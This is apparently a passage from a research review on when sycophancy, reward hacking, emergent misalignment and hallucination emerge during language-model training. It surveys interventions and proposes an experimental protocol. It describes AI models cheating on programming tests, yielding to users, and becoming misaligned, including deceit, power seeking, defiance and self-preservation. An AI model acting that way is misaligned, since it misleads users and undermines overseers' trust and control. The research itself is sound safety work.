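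In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language models on invented words. Each prompt defined endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations, and asked for the missing one. A model could wrongly copy an ending from the most similar example or build the right word from the definitions. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens into the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than the similar example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, the two changes happened together or accuracy improved first. The lag of roughly a trillion tokens in pretraining therefore doesn't show that accuracy can improve only after the requested meaning becomes the stronger influence.

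### Suppressing one change during training

One change in a model sometimes has to happen before another can follow. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads begin to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. This pattern, called syntactic attention structure, appeared suddenly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues dated each onset to the point where its curve bent upwards most sharply.

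To see whether the grammar depended on the structure, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for predicting missing words. The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the highest attention weight that any head gives between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

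| Training | Loss | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar never came. Suppression also made the model worse in general, which could have lowered the grammar score by itself. The last row makes this less likely, because encouraging the structure harmed the model even more but didn't lower its grammar score. The suppressed model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it learned some grammar by other means.

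Brief suppression had a different effect because the structure competes with another way of predicting words. When the model couldn't use grammatical links, at around step 6,000 it began to learn an alternative that probably relies more loosely on the whole text. If the researchers lifted the penalty at step 3,000, the model had already learned some useful patterns, and the structure then formed earlier and more strongly than usual. If they waited until the model had learned the alternative, the structure no longer appeared in a sudden jump. Lifting the penalty while the model was shifting to the alternative gave the worst models. The benefit of brief suppression faded in longer runs.

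Repeat runs alone would not have revealed the dependence. Across seeds, models with more of the structure weren't better at language, perhaps because a model needs only a certain amount of it and every ordinary run reaches that amount. A lack of correlation across seeds is therefore weak evidence against a causal link.

Failure behaviours might also compete, as these strategies do. If suppressing sycophancy makes reward hacking appear earlier, the two might be competing solutions to the same training task. The four arrangements in the table don't include this possibility.

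### Blocking internal features

Researchers can intervene more precisely by blocking particular features while the model trains. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of prompts, while the original gave none.

They chose the features to block in three steps:

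1. Use a sparse autoencoder on the model's 20th layer to find the features that fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened most.
2. Change one feature at a time. Keep it only if pushing it one way makes the original model misaligned, and pushing it the other way makes the misaligned model behave better.
3. Rank the remaining features by how much they can change behaviour before too many answers become incoherent, and keep the top 20.

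They then repeated the fine-tuning from the original model with a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \rho\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0 - z_k)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its strength in the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that misaligned training had strengthened, and $K^-$ contains those it had weakened. The penalty, weighted by $\rho$, applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction.

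Across six kinds of narrow training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the bad advice they were trained on only about 4% less often. Penalizing random features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all. All six experiments used the features found with financial advice, so misalignment from different datasets seems to depend partly on the same features. This is good evidence that one failure has a shared mechanism across several datasets, but it doesn't show that two different failures share a mechanism.

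The experiment also separated two behaviours that the same fine-tuning produces. The model still learned to give bad advice but mostly didn't become harmful elsewhere, so these 20 features can't be the origin of both behaviours. The two may come from separate changes, or the bad advice may normally lead to broader harm through the features that the penalty blocked.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They first suspected the layers after the 20th, which the penalty doesn't reach, but misalignment came back even when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the 20th layer's activity with the original model's during text generation. They then searched that layer again and found other features that could produce misalignment. Blocking these along with the original set kept misalignment lower, so the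 longer training had probably produced the same behaviour through different features.

A failure that still appears when a feature is blocked may have started through that feature in the ordinary run. If blocking a shared feature removed two failures and both later returned, researchers should check whether they returned together. If they returned separately, that would suggest they can also develop independently.

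### A protocol for sycophancy and reward hacking

Nobody has yet combined these tests on two failures. The protocol below applies them to the pair from the opening example.

1. **Fix the plan.** Start from a public base model, such as Olmo 3 7B. Use a reinforcement learning run that mixes conversations scored by a reward model with programming tasks scored by tests. Choose the behavioural tests, the onset rule, the largest lag that counts as co-emergence and ten harmless behaviours for comparison.
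2. **Repeat the ordinary run with ten seeds.** Save 40 checkpoints from each. Continue only if the two onsets coincide in most runs, and check whether they move together after subtracting the average shift of the harmless behaviours.
3. **Delay one kind of task.** Hold back the conversations at first in five runs and the programming tasks in five others, keeping the totals equal. If the model becomes sycophantic before it has trained on any conversations, the programming tasks must be teaching something that both failures share.
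4. **Keep the model from learning one failure.** In five runs, leave programs that contain the expected test results out of the updates. In five more, leave out answers that give in to the user. In another five, leave out the same number of random answers.
5. **Block the suspected shared feature.** Find it with separate runs and prompts, then block it in five runs and block random features in five others. Train some of these runs for longer to see whether the failures return.

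A common origin would be the best explanation if blocking the feature weakened both failures and little else, and leaving out the hard-coded programs didn't affect sycophancy. If leaving them out also prevented sycophancy, a causal chain would be more likely.

This adds up to 45 runs and 1,800 checkpoints. With 500 prompts per failure, researchers would have to score 1.8 million answers, before counting the harmless behaviours. The compute needed for training depends mostly on the phase. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At 40% of an A100 processor's peak speed, one run like those of Şahin and colleagues would take about 560 hours, and one like those of Sam and colleagues about 13,600. A pass through the data in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment would take less than half an hour if the examples average 500 tokens. Reinforcement learning needs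 more compute than such brief fine-tuning because the model has to write many answers, but 45 runs of it are far more realistic than 45 pretraining runs.

An intervention can give misleading results if it harms the model generally. For example, a model that can no longer write working programs may also stop cheating on programming tasks. In the copying experiment, the loss on ordinary text at step 5,000 was 3.76 with the intervention and 2.67 without it. Part of that gap was intended, since ordinary text contains many repeated phrases that copying helps predict. Researchers should therefore test other abilities and include a control model with similar general damage but no targeted intervention.

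Incomplete suppression can cause the opposite error. If the filter in step 4 misses a fifth of the hard-coded programs, the model may still learn to cheat, and sycophancy would then appear at its usual checkpoint even if cheating normally leads to it. Researchers should report how much of the first failure remained before interpreting the timing of the second.

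## Sycophancy and harmful traits from pretraining to the released model

Even without such interventions, published checkpoints show when some failures appear in real training runs. Researchers have tracked sycophancy most closely, but also hostile character traits and, in small models trained for the purpose, hallucination.

### Directions for character traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four traits in Olmo 3 7B: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so they had it continue a text about a man called Alex. One version described Alex as bent on causing harm and another as strongly ethical. Each version ended partway through a sentence about a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model wrote the rest.

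An AI judge scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. For each trait they then averaged the model's activations at one layer over the two kinds of text and subtracted:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. To test whether it affects what the model writes, they added it to the activations $h$ while the model answered new, neutral prompts:

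$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, so the same strength $c$ gives a comparable push at every checkpoint. Pushing the activations this way is called steering, and its effect is how much more of the trait the judge detects with steering than without it.

An "evil" direction was among those that appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It was already at or near full strength then, so most of its growth may have come before the model was fluent enough to test. Poor fluency limited how early directions could be detected, but some checkpoints that seldom produced a passable continuation still yielded directions that steered as well as later ones.

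Early directions also steered the finished assistant, even though they differed a lot from the final ones. Their cosine similarity with the final directions (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated) started at about 0.3 and rose steadily. In post-training, SFT weakened steering only for the impolite trait, while steering for the evil and sycophantic traits weakened at DPO.

#### Evil and sycophancy

The evil and sycophancy directions seem to have changed at the same two points in training, but neither overlap is good evidence of a common origin. Both directions became detectable at about the time the model became fluent, and both traits require fluency. Both weakened at DPO, but the preference data could have discouraged harmful and flattering answers separately.

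The other evidence suggests that the traits developed separately. They differed in onset and maximum effect. On a two-dimensional map of the directions, the evil and impolite directions moved along parallel paths through pretraining, while the sycophantic direction stayed close to where it started. That pattern would be a little surprising if a single change had produced both evil and sycophancy.

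I wouldn't rely much on the map, though, because a direction depends on how researchers elicit the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted "evil" from dialogues and from short stories. All three directions steered the model, yet the similarity between any two was below 0.5. A trait's content can also change during pretraining. In Olmo 3, the "evil" passages became more sadistic early on, and the sycophantic ones became less evasive. Apertus showed only the first change.

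### Giving way on a planted answer

Being able to write flattery is different from flattering users. Huang and Cai ran the fullest study of whether models flatter users, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote, or planted, the assistant's first verdict on each moral story so that every checkpoint had the same answer to defend. Otherwise, a change in yielding could have come from a change in the model's opinion of the story.

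Every story was run with both verdicts from the assistant, wrong and acceptable. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. After the assistant gives its verdict, the user states an opinion, merely objects, or makes a neutral remark.

Let $P(r,u)$ be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" after planted verdict $r$ and user turn $u$, with $W$ for wrong, $A$ for acceptable and $n$ for the neutral remark. Deference is how far the model follows the user's side, whichever verdict it started from:

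$$\delta = \tfrac14\bigl[P(W,W)+P(A,W)-P(W,A)-P(A,A)\bigr].$$

Its maximum is 0.5. Capitulation is how much more often the model drops the planted verdict under an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark:

$$S = \tfrac12\bigl[P(W,n)-P(W,A)+P(A,W)-P(A,n)\bigr].$$

Huang and Cai calculated capitulation separately for bare challenges, such as "Are you sure?", which name no alternative.

In Olmo 3 7B, both measures jumped in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. Deference rose from 0.21 to 0.43, alongside the rise in capitulation to a stated opinion described earlier, from 0.24 to 0.59. This looks like two kinds of sycophancy emerging together, but the measures overlap by definition:

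$$S = \delta + (\kappa_n - \kappa).$$

The terms in brackets measure how strongly the planted verdict still affects the second verdict after a neutral remark ($\kappa_n$) and after a stated opinion ($\kappa$). Deference therefore accounts for 22 of the 35 points by which capitulation rose. The other 13 points roughly match how much steadier the model became without pressure, so the two increases are closer to one finding than to two.

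Capitulation to a bare challenge is a more independent measure, and it appeared later. It was still −0.03 at step 2,000 and reached 0.17 at step 4,000. Because the checkpoints are 2,000 steps apart, the true lag could be anywhere between almost zero and almost 4,000 steps (about 8 billion tokens).

When the user gave an opinion in the first message, before the assistant had said anything, deference stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 throughout. The model therefore already followed opinions before mid-training. The jump was in its response to an opinion that came after its own verdict, perhaps because the instruction data taught it how conversations work. But the learning rate also changes in mid-training, so the new data may not be the only cause. Huang and Cai also saw the jump only in prompts with plain speaker labels.

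#### Other lineages have other dates

K2 Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai measured, and neither tendency showed a sustained trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. In the first version of Apertus 8B, capitulation to a stated opinion stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT and ended at 0.30. Apertus had seen instruction-style text during pretraining, so the presence of such text alone doesn't determine when sycophancy develops.

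In most of the 30 lineages, sycophancy was present before post-training, which then raised it in some and lowered it in others. The median change in capitulation from base model to released model was 0.11. Starting from the same Olmo 3 7B base, conversational post-training lowered capitulation and reasoning post-training raised it, by about 0.15 at most.

These dates vary much more than the order in which models learn simple language skills, so finding a shared onset in Olmo 3 would give little reason to expect one in Apertus.

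### The questions on which a model gives way

Two models can be equally sycophantic on average and still give in to pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai recorded this in an "item map", a list of how strongly pressure affects a model's verdict on each of the 240 stories.

Maps can look alike just because both models waver on the same stories without any pressure. Huang and Cai therefore first predicted the released model's map from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the earlier checkpoint's own map and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared:

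$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the map}}{\text{squared error without the map}}.$$

For Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for stated opinions give the following results.

| Source of the prediction | Remaining error removed |
|---|---|
| The shared base model | 3% |
| Tülu's own SFT checkpoint | 44% |
| Tülu's own DPO checkpoint | 85% |
| Best sibling: Meta's assistant from the same base | 19% |

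Assistants built on the same base model can respond very differently to an opposing opinion. In the peanut story, one raised the probability of dropping the planted verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

The maps changed a lot from one checkpoint to the next during pretraining. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 series, one checkpoint's map typically removed only 1 to 13% of the error in predicting the next one's. K2 Horizon's map was more stable during mid-training, but it still predicted little of the released model's map. The main exceptions to this late formation were models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For five of these, the base model's map, covering all 13 kinds of pressure, removed 33 to 94% of the error in predicting the later model's map.

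A developer could use an earlier checkpoint to choose test questions for the released model. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of stories on which Tülu 3 70B gave way most under pressure. A list of the same length from its DPO checkpoint included 90% of those stories, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model and 20% for a random choice.

When sycophancy appears to emerge in a model can depend on whether researchers measure its average level or which questions trigger it. Average sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B jumped in mid-training, but the pattern of questions that trigger it in the released model formed during SFT and DPO. If reward hacking first appeared during SFT, a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that sycophancy came first, and could miss a change in post-training that shaped both.

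The maps also show why overlapping test items need a control. In the Olmo 3 7B base model, the maps for stated opinions and bare challenges had a correlation of 0.83, which fell to 0.42 after Huang and Cai controlled for the model's answers without pressure. In released models, the median correlation fell similarly, from 0.59 to 0.32. Much of the apparent link between the two forms of yielding came from stories on which the models gave unstable answers even without pressure.

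### Whether base models give up their own answers

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion about base models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions that each model could already answer correctly. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

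Their method separates how hard a claim pushes the model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the wrong answer that the claim names. Without the claim, the model's own answer leads by

$$g_0 = \log\frac{p(\hat a)}{p(x)}.$$

The push is how much the user's claim reduces this lead. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, depending on the model and dataset, so a released model can change its answer less often than its base model even when the push is just as large.

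Claims in the prompt shifted every base model's answers. In 196 of 200 comparisons between claims with different speakers or wordings, the same claim had the larger effect on both the base models and the models trained from them. Some of this apparent deference is probably priming, because mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of attributing the answer to a professor.

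The results after an objection were very different. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure gave up at most 20% of their answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest ones. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers. This behaviour was already present after SFT, and in Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage.

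Does this contradict Huang and Cai, who found yielding before post-training in most lineages? I think differences between the tests explain most of the conflict:

- **The kind of pressure.** Huang and Cai's large early effects came from opinions that named the other verdict. The bare challenge had no effect in Olmo 3 until after step 2,000 of mid-training. Yao and colleagues also found a bigger effect when the user named an alternative, which the Llama 3.1 base model then adopted about half the time.
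- **Whose answer it was.** A model defending its own correct answer usually has a reason to keep it. A planted verdict may be one it would never have given.
- **Which models they tested.** The three measurable base models were Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter, and Olmo 3, whose mid-training includes instruction data, wasn't in the study.

Sycophancy measurements also depend on whether a study subtracts a control. Huang and Cai tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model on factual claims and found that an opposing opinion made it drop the planted verdict only 6 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did, or 13 points with chat markers. Yao and colleagues did not subtract a control from their figure of about half. The questions also differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the same base model can look very sycophantic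 or hardly sycophantic at all, depending on the test. Running both tests on Olmo 3's mid-training checkpoints would show how much disagreement remains.

### Scores after each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tests the common belief that sycophancy comes from preference optimization, which teaches models to flatter because people prefer flattering answers. It runs three published benchmarks on three open model lineages. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after increasingly forceful rebuttals. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model chooses the one of two options that matches the user's stated views, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures flattery and evasion in personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

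| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
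| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of what it would be after preference optimization. That stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is fairly strong evidence that preference optimization wasn't the main source of sycophancy in these models.

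The source is less clear. The base models were the most sycophantic on SycEval but the least on the other two benchmarks. The SycEval score counts every switch from a right answer to a wrong one, so some of the base models' high scores may reflect the kind of unsteadiness that Huang and Cai found with their neutral remark.

The table also leaves out some large swings. SmolLM3's score on SycEval fell from 65.9% to 24.5% by the end of mid-training, then rose to 53.4% at SFT. Dating a failure by when it first exceeds a threshold would place sycophancy in pretraining and leave out its return. In Olmo 3, agreement with the user's opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

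To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues extracted a sycophancy direction from each final model and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. On average, preference examples scored about the same as SFT examples in SmolLM3, higher in Olmo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each lineage were all SFT datasets.

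These measurements don't completely rule out a role for preference optimization. In all three lineages, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones did. Some of the SFT answers also came from other AI models that had already been through preference training, so human preferences may have entered indirectly. The direction may also be a poor measure of sycophancy in Olmo 3, where pushing the model along it raised a judge's sycophancy score only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100.

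### Hallucination and the learning of facts

Hallucination has a clearer link to pretraining, but most of the evidence on its timing comes from artificial data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on new wordings, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

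Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was, for example how many people came from each city. Its performance then stayed flat at the level of a model with no information about any individual. Finally, it began to connect names with facts. The length of the flat phase was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

Hallucination appeared with this last phase. As soon as the models began to recall facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who were not in their training data. A plausible reason is that the models had learned to retrieve a fact when given a name and did the same with unfamiliar names.

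Suppose people's birthplaces are spread evenly over 200 cities. During the flat phase, the model gives each city a probability of 0.5%, so its average loss is $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. If it later gives 90% to one city for a stranger, it will be right only once in 200 times. Its average loss on strangers rises to about 7.6, so the loss can reveal the overconfidence without a judge.

The date of onset therefore depends on what counts as hallucination. A model in the flat phase will still name a city if it has to write a biography, and it will be wrong 199 times in 200. If a test counts false statements, hallucination begins as soon as the model can write the sentence, before it knows any individual facts, but if the test counts unjustified confidence, it begins when the model starts to learn those facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a result by Kalai and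 Vempala about false statements, which is that even a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain types of fact.

Knowledge and overconfidence are better candidates for a common origin than any pair of failures discussed so far, although only overconfidence is a failure. Zucchet and colleagues also changed when knowledge emerges by saving a trained model's attention patterns and imposing them on a new model from the start of training. When the patterns came from after the flat phase, the new model skipped that phase. If overconfidence about strangers also began earlier in such runs, this would be much stronger evidence of a common origin than the fact that both begin at the same time.

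A large model trained on ordinary text may not start hallucinating at a single point in training. It learns common facts sooner than rare ones, so it could become overconfident about footballers and about minor officials at different times. Reasoning errors may also develop separately. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) traces these errors to two patterns that form in pretraining, which it calls path reuse and path compression, and examines why some of the lost reasoning steps are hard to restore through fine-tuning.

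### Neurons that affect both hallucination and sycophancy

The most direct evidence of a link between hallucination and sycophancy comes from finished models. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. They had six models answer trivia questions several times, measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote the answer, and trained a classifier that could use only a few neurons.

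Classifiers using fewer than one in a thousand neurons distinguished false answers from true ones with 70 to 84% accuracy on trivia questions, compared with 56 to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They mostly worked on other kinds of questions too. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the chosen neurons did worse than random ones.

Gao and colleagues then turned the activity of these neurons down or up, to as much as three times its normal level. Turning it up generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, rely on misleading text, follow harmful instructions and abandon correct answers when challenged, though the effect wasn't steady in every model. They interpret the neurons as reflecting a general tendency to comply, which leads a model to answer when it lacks the information and to agree when the user objects.

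This is stronger evidence than both failures appearing at the same checkpoint, because changing one part of the model affected both. A convincing test would still need to check whether the change also affects ordinary abilities and whether changing random neurons has the same effect.

The neurons also predicted hallucination in the corresponding base models, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons originate in pretraining. This doesn't show at which checkpoint they formed or whether they already caused sycophancy in the base models. If similar neurons exist in Apertus by the end of pretraining, something else must explain why its sycophancy rose only at SFT. Hallucination and sycophancy could share a component and still begin far apart in training, with hallucination appearing as the model learns facts and sycophancy only after it learns to answer a user.

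## Failures that appear during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Hallucination and sycophancy seem to begin in different phases of training, so even widely spaced checkpoints can show which begins first. Failures that begin in the same phase are harder to separate. Fine-tuning runs are well suited to this because they are short enough for researchers to repeat them and save a checkpoint every few steps.

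### The narrow task and the broader harm

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Each run made one pass through the data, in about 43 steps, and nearly every model had two runs with different seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed.

For each of these seven runs, they found the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than its control. They then measured how much of the coding task it had learned by that point:

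$$\text{task learned at step } t = \frac{c_0 - c_t}{c_0 - c_T}\times 100\%.$$

Here $c_t$ measures how secure the model's code is at step $t$, and $T$ is the final step. The score $c_t$ falls as the model learns to write insecure code.

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint before misalignment | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100.0% |
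| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training a model beyond the point where it has learned the task. In five of the seven runs, stopping training early would have avoided misalignment, with the model still learning at least 90% of the task.

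Models became misaligned after learning most of the task, but this sometimes happened early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned soon after step 8, about a fifth of the way through the run, because it had already learned nearly the whole task. The timing also depends a lot on chance. In the two runs of Qwen3-235B, misalignment appeared 12 steps apart, which is more than a quarter of the run.

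The onset steps in the table are approximate. The paper reports saving checkpoints every 5 steps, but every onset in the table is a multiple of 4, and other tables include steps 1, 3 and 31. Whatever the schedule was, an onset could fall several steps later than listed, which is roughly a tenth of the run.

The comparison also uses different rules for the task and for misalignment. The task counts as learned once performance reaches a set share of its final level, while misalignment counts only once it is statistically significant. If both had risen slowly from the first step, misalignment would still have seemed to come later. Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backwards from the end of the run and stopped at the first checkpoint without a significant difference, so one noisy result late in training could make the measured onset too late.

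#### Misalignment before its apparent onset

A further experiment suggests that one of the two consistently misaligned models, Qwen3-235B, had changed before it showed any misalignment on ordinary prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein took models from before the apparent onset and gave them system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the model trained on secure code. Much of the tendency was therefore present before the apparent onset, which mainly marks when the model began to show it without encouragement.

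In DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, the lag between learning the task and becoming misaligned is more likely to reflect a real delay inside the model. Under the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code model's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

#### A gradual rise that looks like a delay

Betley and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about early stopping, because their model kept improving at the coding task after harmful answers had begun to spread. The two studies used different models, but how they measured learning may contribute as much to the disagreement. A task score can level off while the model is still fitting its training data more closely.

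Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with the loss on the narrow training data instead of a task score. In most of the combinations of model and data they tested, misalignment rose linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added the same amount of misalignment. If that amount were 5 percentage points, a fall in the loss from 1.6 to 0.8 would add 5 points, and so would a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, when the task score might barely be changing. Half the misalignment could therefore appear after the model seemed to have finished learning the task, even though misalignment and task performance had both been rising from the start.

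Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to learn the narrow task without the broader harm. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). They then searched for exceptions, meaning pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss was also better aligned. On 24 questions from a set about harmful behaviour, the largest exception was 14 points on a 100-point scale. On all 320 questions it was 1.5 points, so most of the apparent exceptions came from using a small test.

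This is decent evidence that the learning schedule alone doesn't separate the two, at least for one model and one dataset. Other methods may still separate them. BLOCK-EM, the feature-blocking experiment described earlier, removed most of the broader harm but kept most of the bad financial advice.

### Whether different harms begin together

Broad misalignment is a collection of failures. Schreiber and Goldstein use 240 unfinished sentences to test for eight kinds: deceit, power seeking, violence, prejudice, disregard for people's safety, disregard for the law, defiance of human orders, and attempts at self-preservation.

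If a single change made a model misaligned, we might expect failure rates in all eight categories to rise at about the same checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein report only the combined score over training, so their paper doesn't show whether this happened. Their completions could give a rough answer. Each category has 30 prompts with three completions each, or 90 completions per checkpoint. Against a control that fails 2% of the time, a single category would have to reach about 9% to count as an onset, compared with about 4% for all 720 completions. These thresholds treat the three completions of each prompt as independent. They are probably correlated, which would raise the thresholds.

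They did separately track when one other failure appeared, using TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that people commonly believe. Of about 23 runs that trained models on insecure code, 13 made the model significantly less truthful, seven made it broadly misaligned, and five did both. About four runs would do both by chance, so the overlap is little evidence of a connection.

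The dates in those five runs don't follow a consistent order either. The table puts together the last checkpoint before each failure.

| Run | Broad misalignment | Untruthfulness | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | Step 8 | Step 12 | Misalignment |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | Step 8 | Step 8 | Same checkpoint |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | Step 36 | Step 3 | Untruthfulness |
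| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | Step 12 | Step 36 | Misalignment |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | Step 28 | Step 32 | Misalignment |

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours close in meaning to the training task fail first, and they place truthfulness closer to insecure code than general alignment is. More models did lose truthfulness than general alignment, but among the runs where both failed, truthfulness failed first in only one.

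In DeepSeek-V3.1, harmfulness and untruthfulness appeared at most about one checkpoint apart under both seeds, which on its own would suggest that they emerge together. But in the base version of the same model, untruthfulness appeared 33 steps before harmfulness. A single change with a fixed effect on both failures can't easily explain that. The base model might have needed a stronger push to become harmful than to become untruthful. If so, the lag depends on the model's earlier training, and the timing in one version is a poor guide to the timing in the other.

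The failures appeared in a more regular order with medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became broadly misaligned, and after step 4 every model showed significant misalignment. Seven also became untruthful. In five of those seven, untruthfulness appeared 1 to 36 steps after misalignment. In the sixth, both failures appeared at the same checkpoint, and the seventh had no safe checkpoint on either test.

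The early onset of misalignment with medical advice is less surprising given that some of the test sentences concern people's safety. A model trained to endanger patients may fail these by doing roughly what it was taught. The paper reports that 93% of the task was learned before misalignment appeared with insecure code, but only 38.6% with medical advice. However, the medical figure measures progress in the training loss, not in a task score. The step counts are a fairer comparison, and they also show an earlier onset with medical data.

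### Hallucination before malice

*Emergent Misalignment* is the only study designed to compare the timing of two failures during fine-tuning. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six runs, each using either 9,986 medical or 7,444 mathematical examples with normal, mildly bad or strongly bad answers. Each run had 210 to 281 checkpoints, one every two steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored the checkpoints' answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination, malice (called "evil" in the paper) and coherence.

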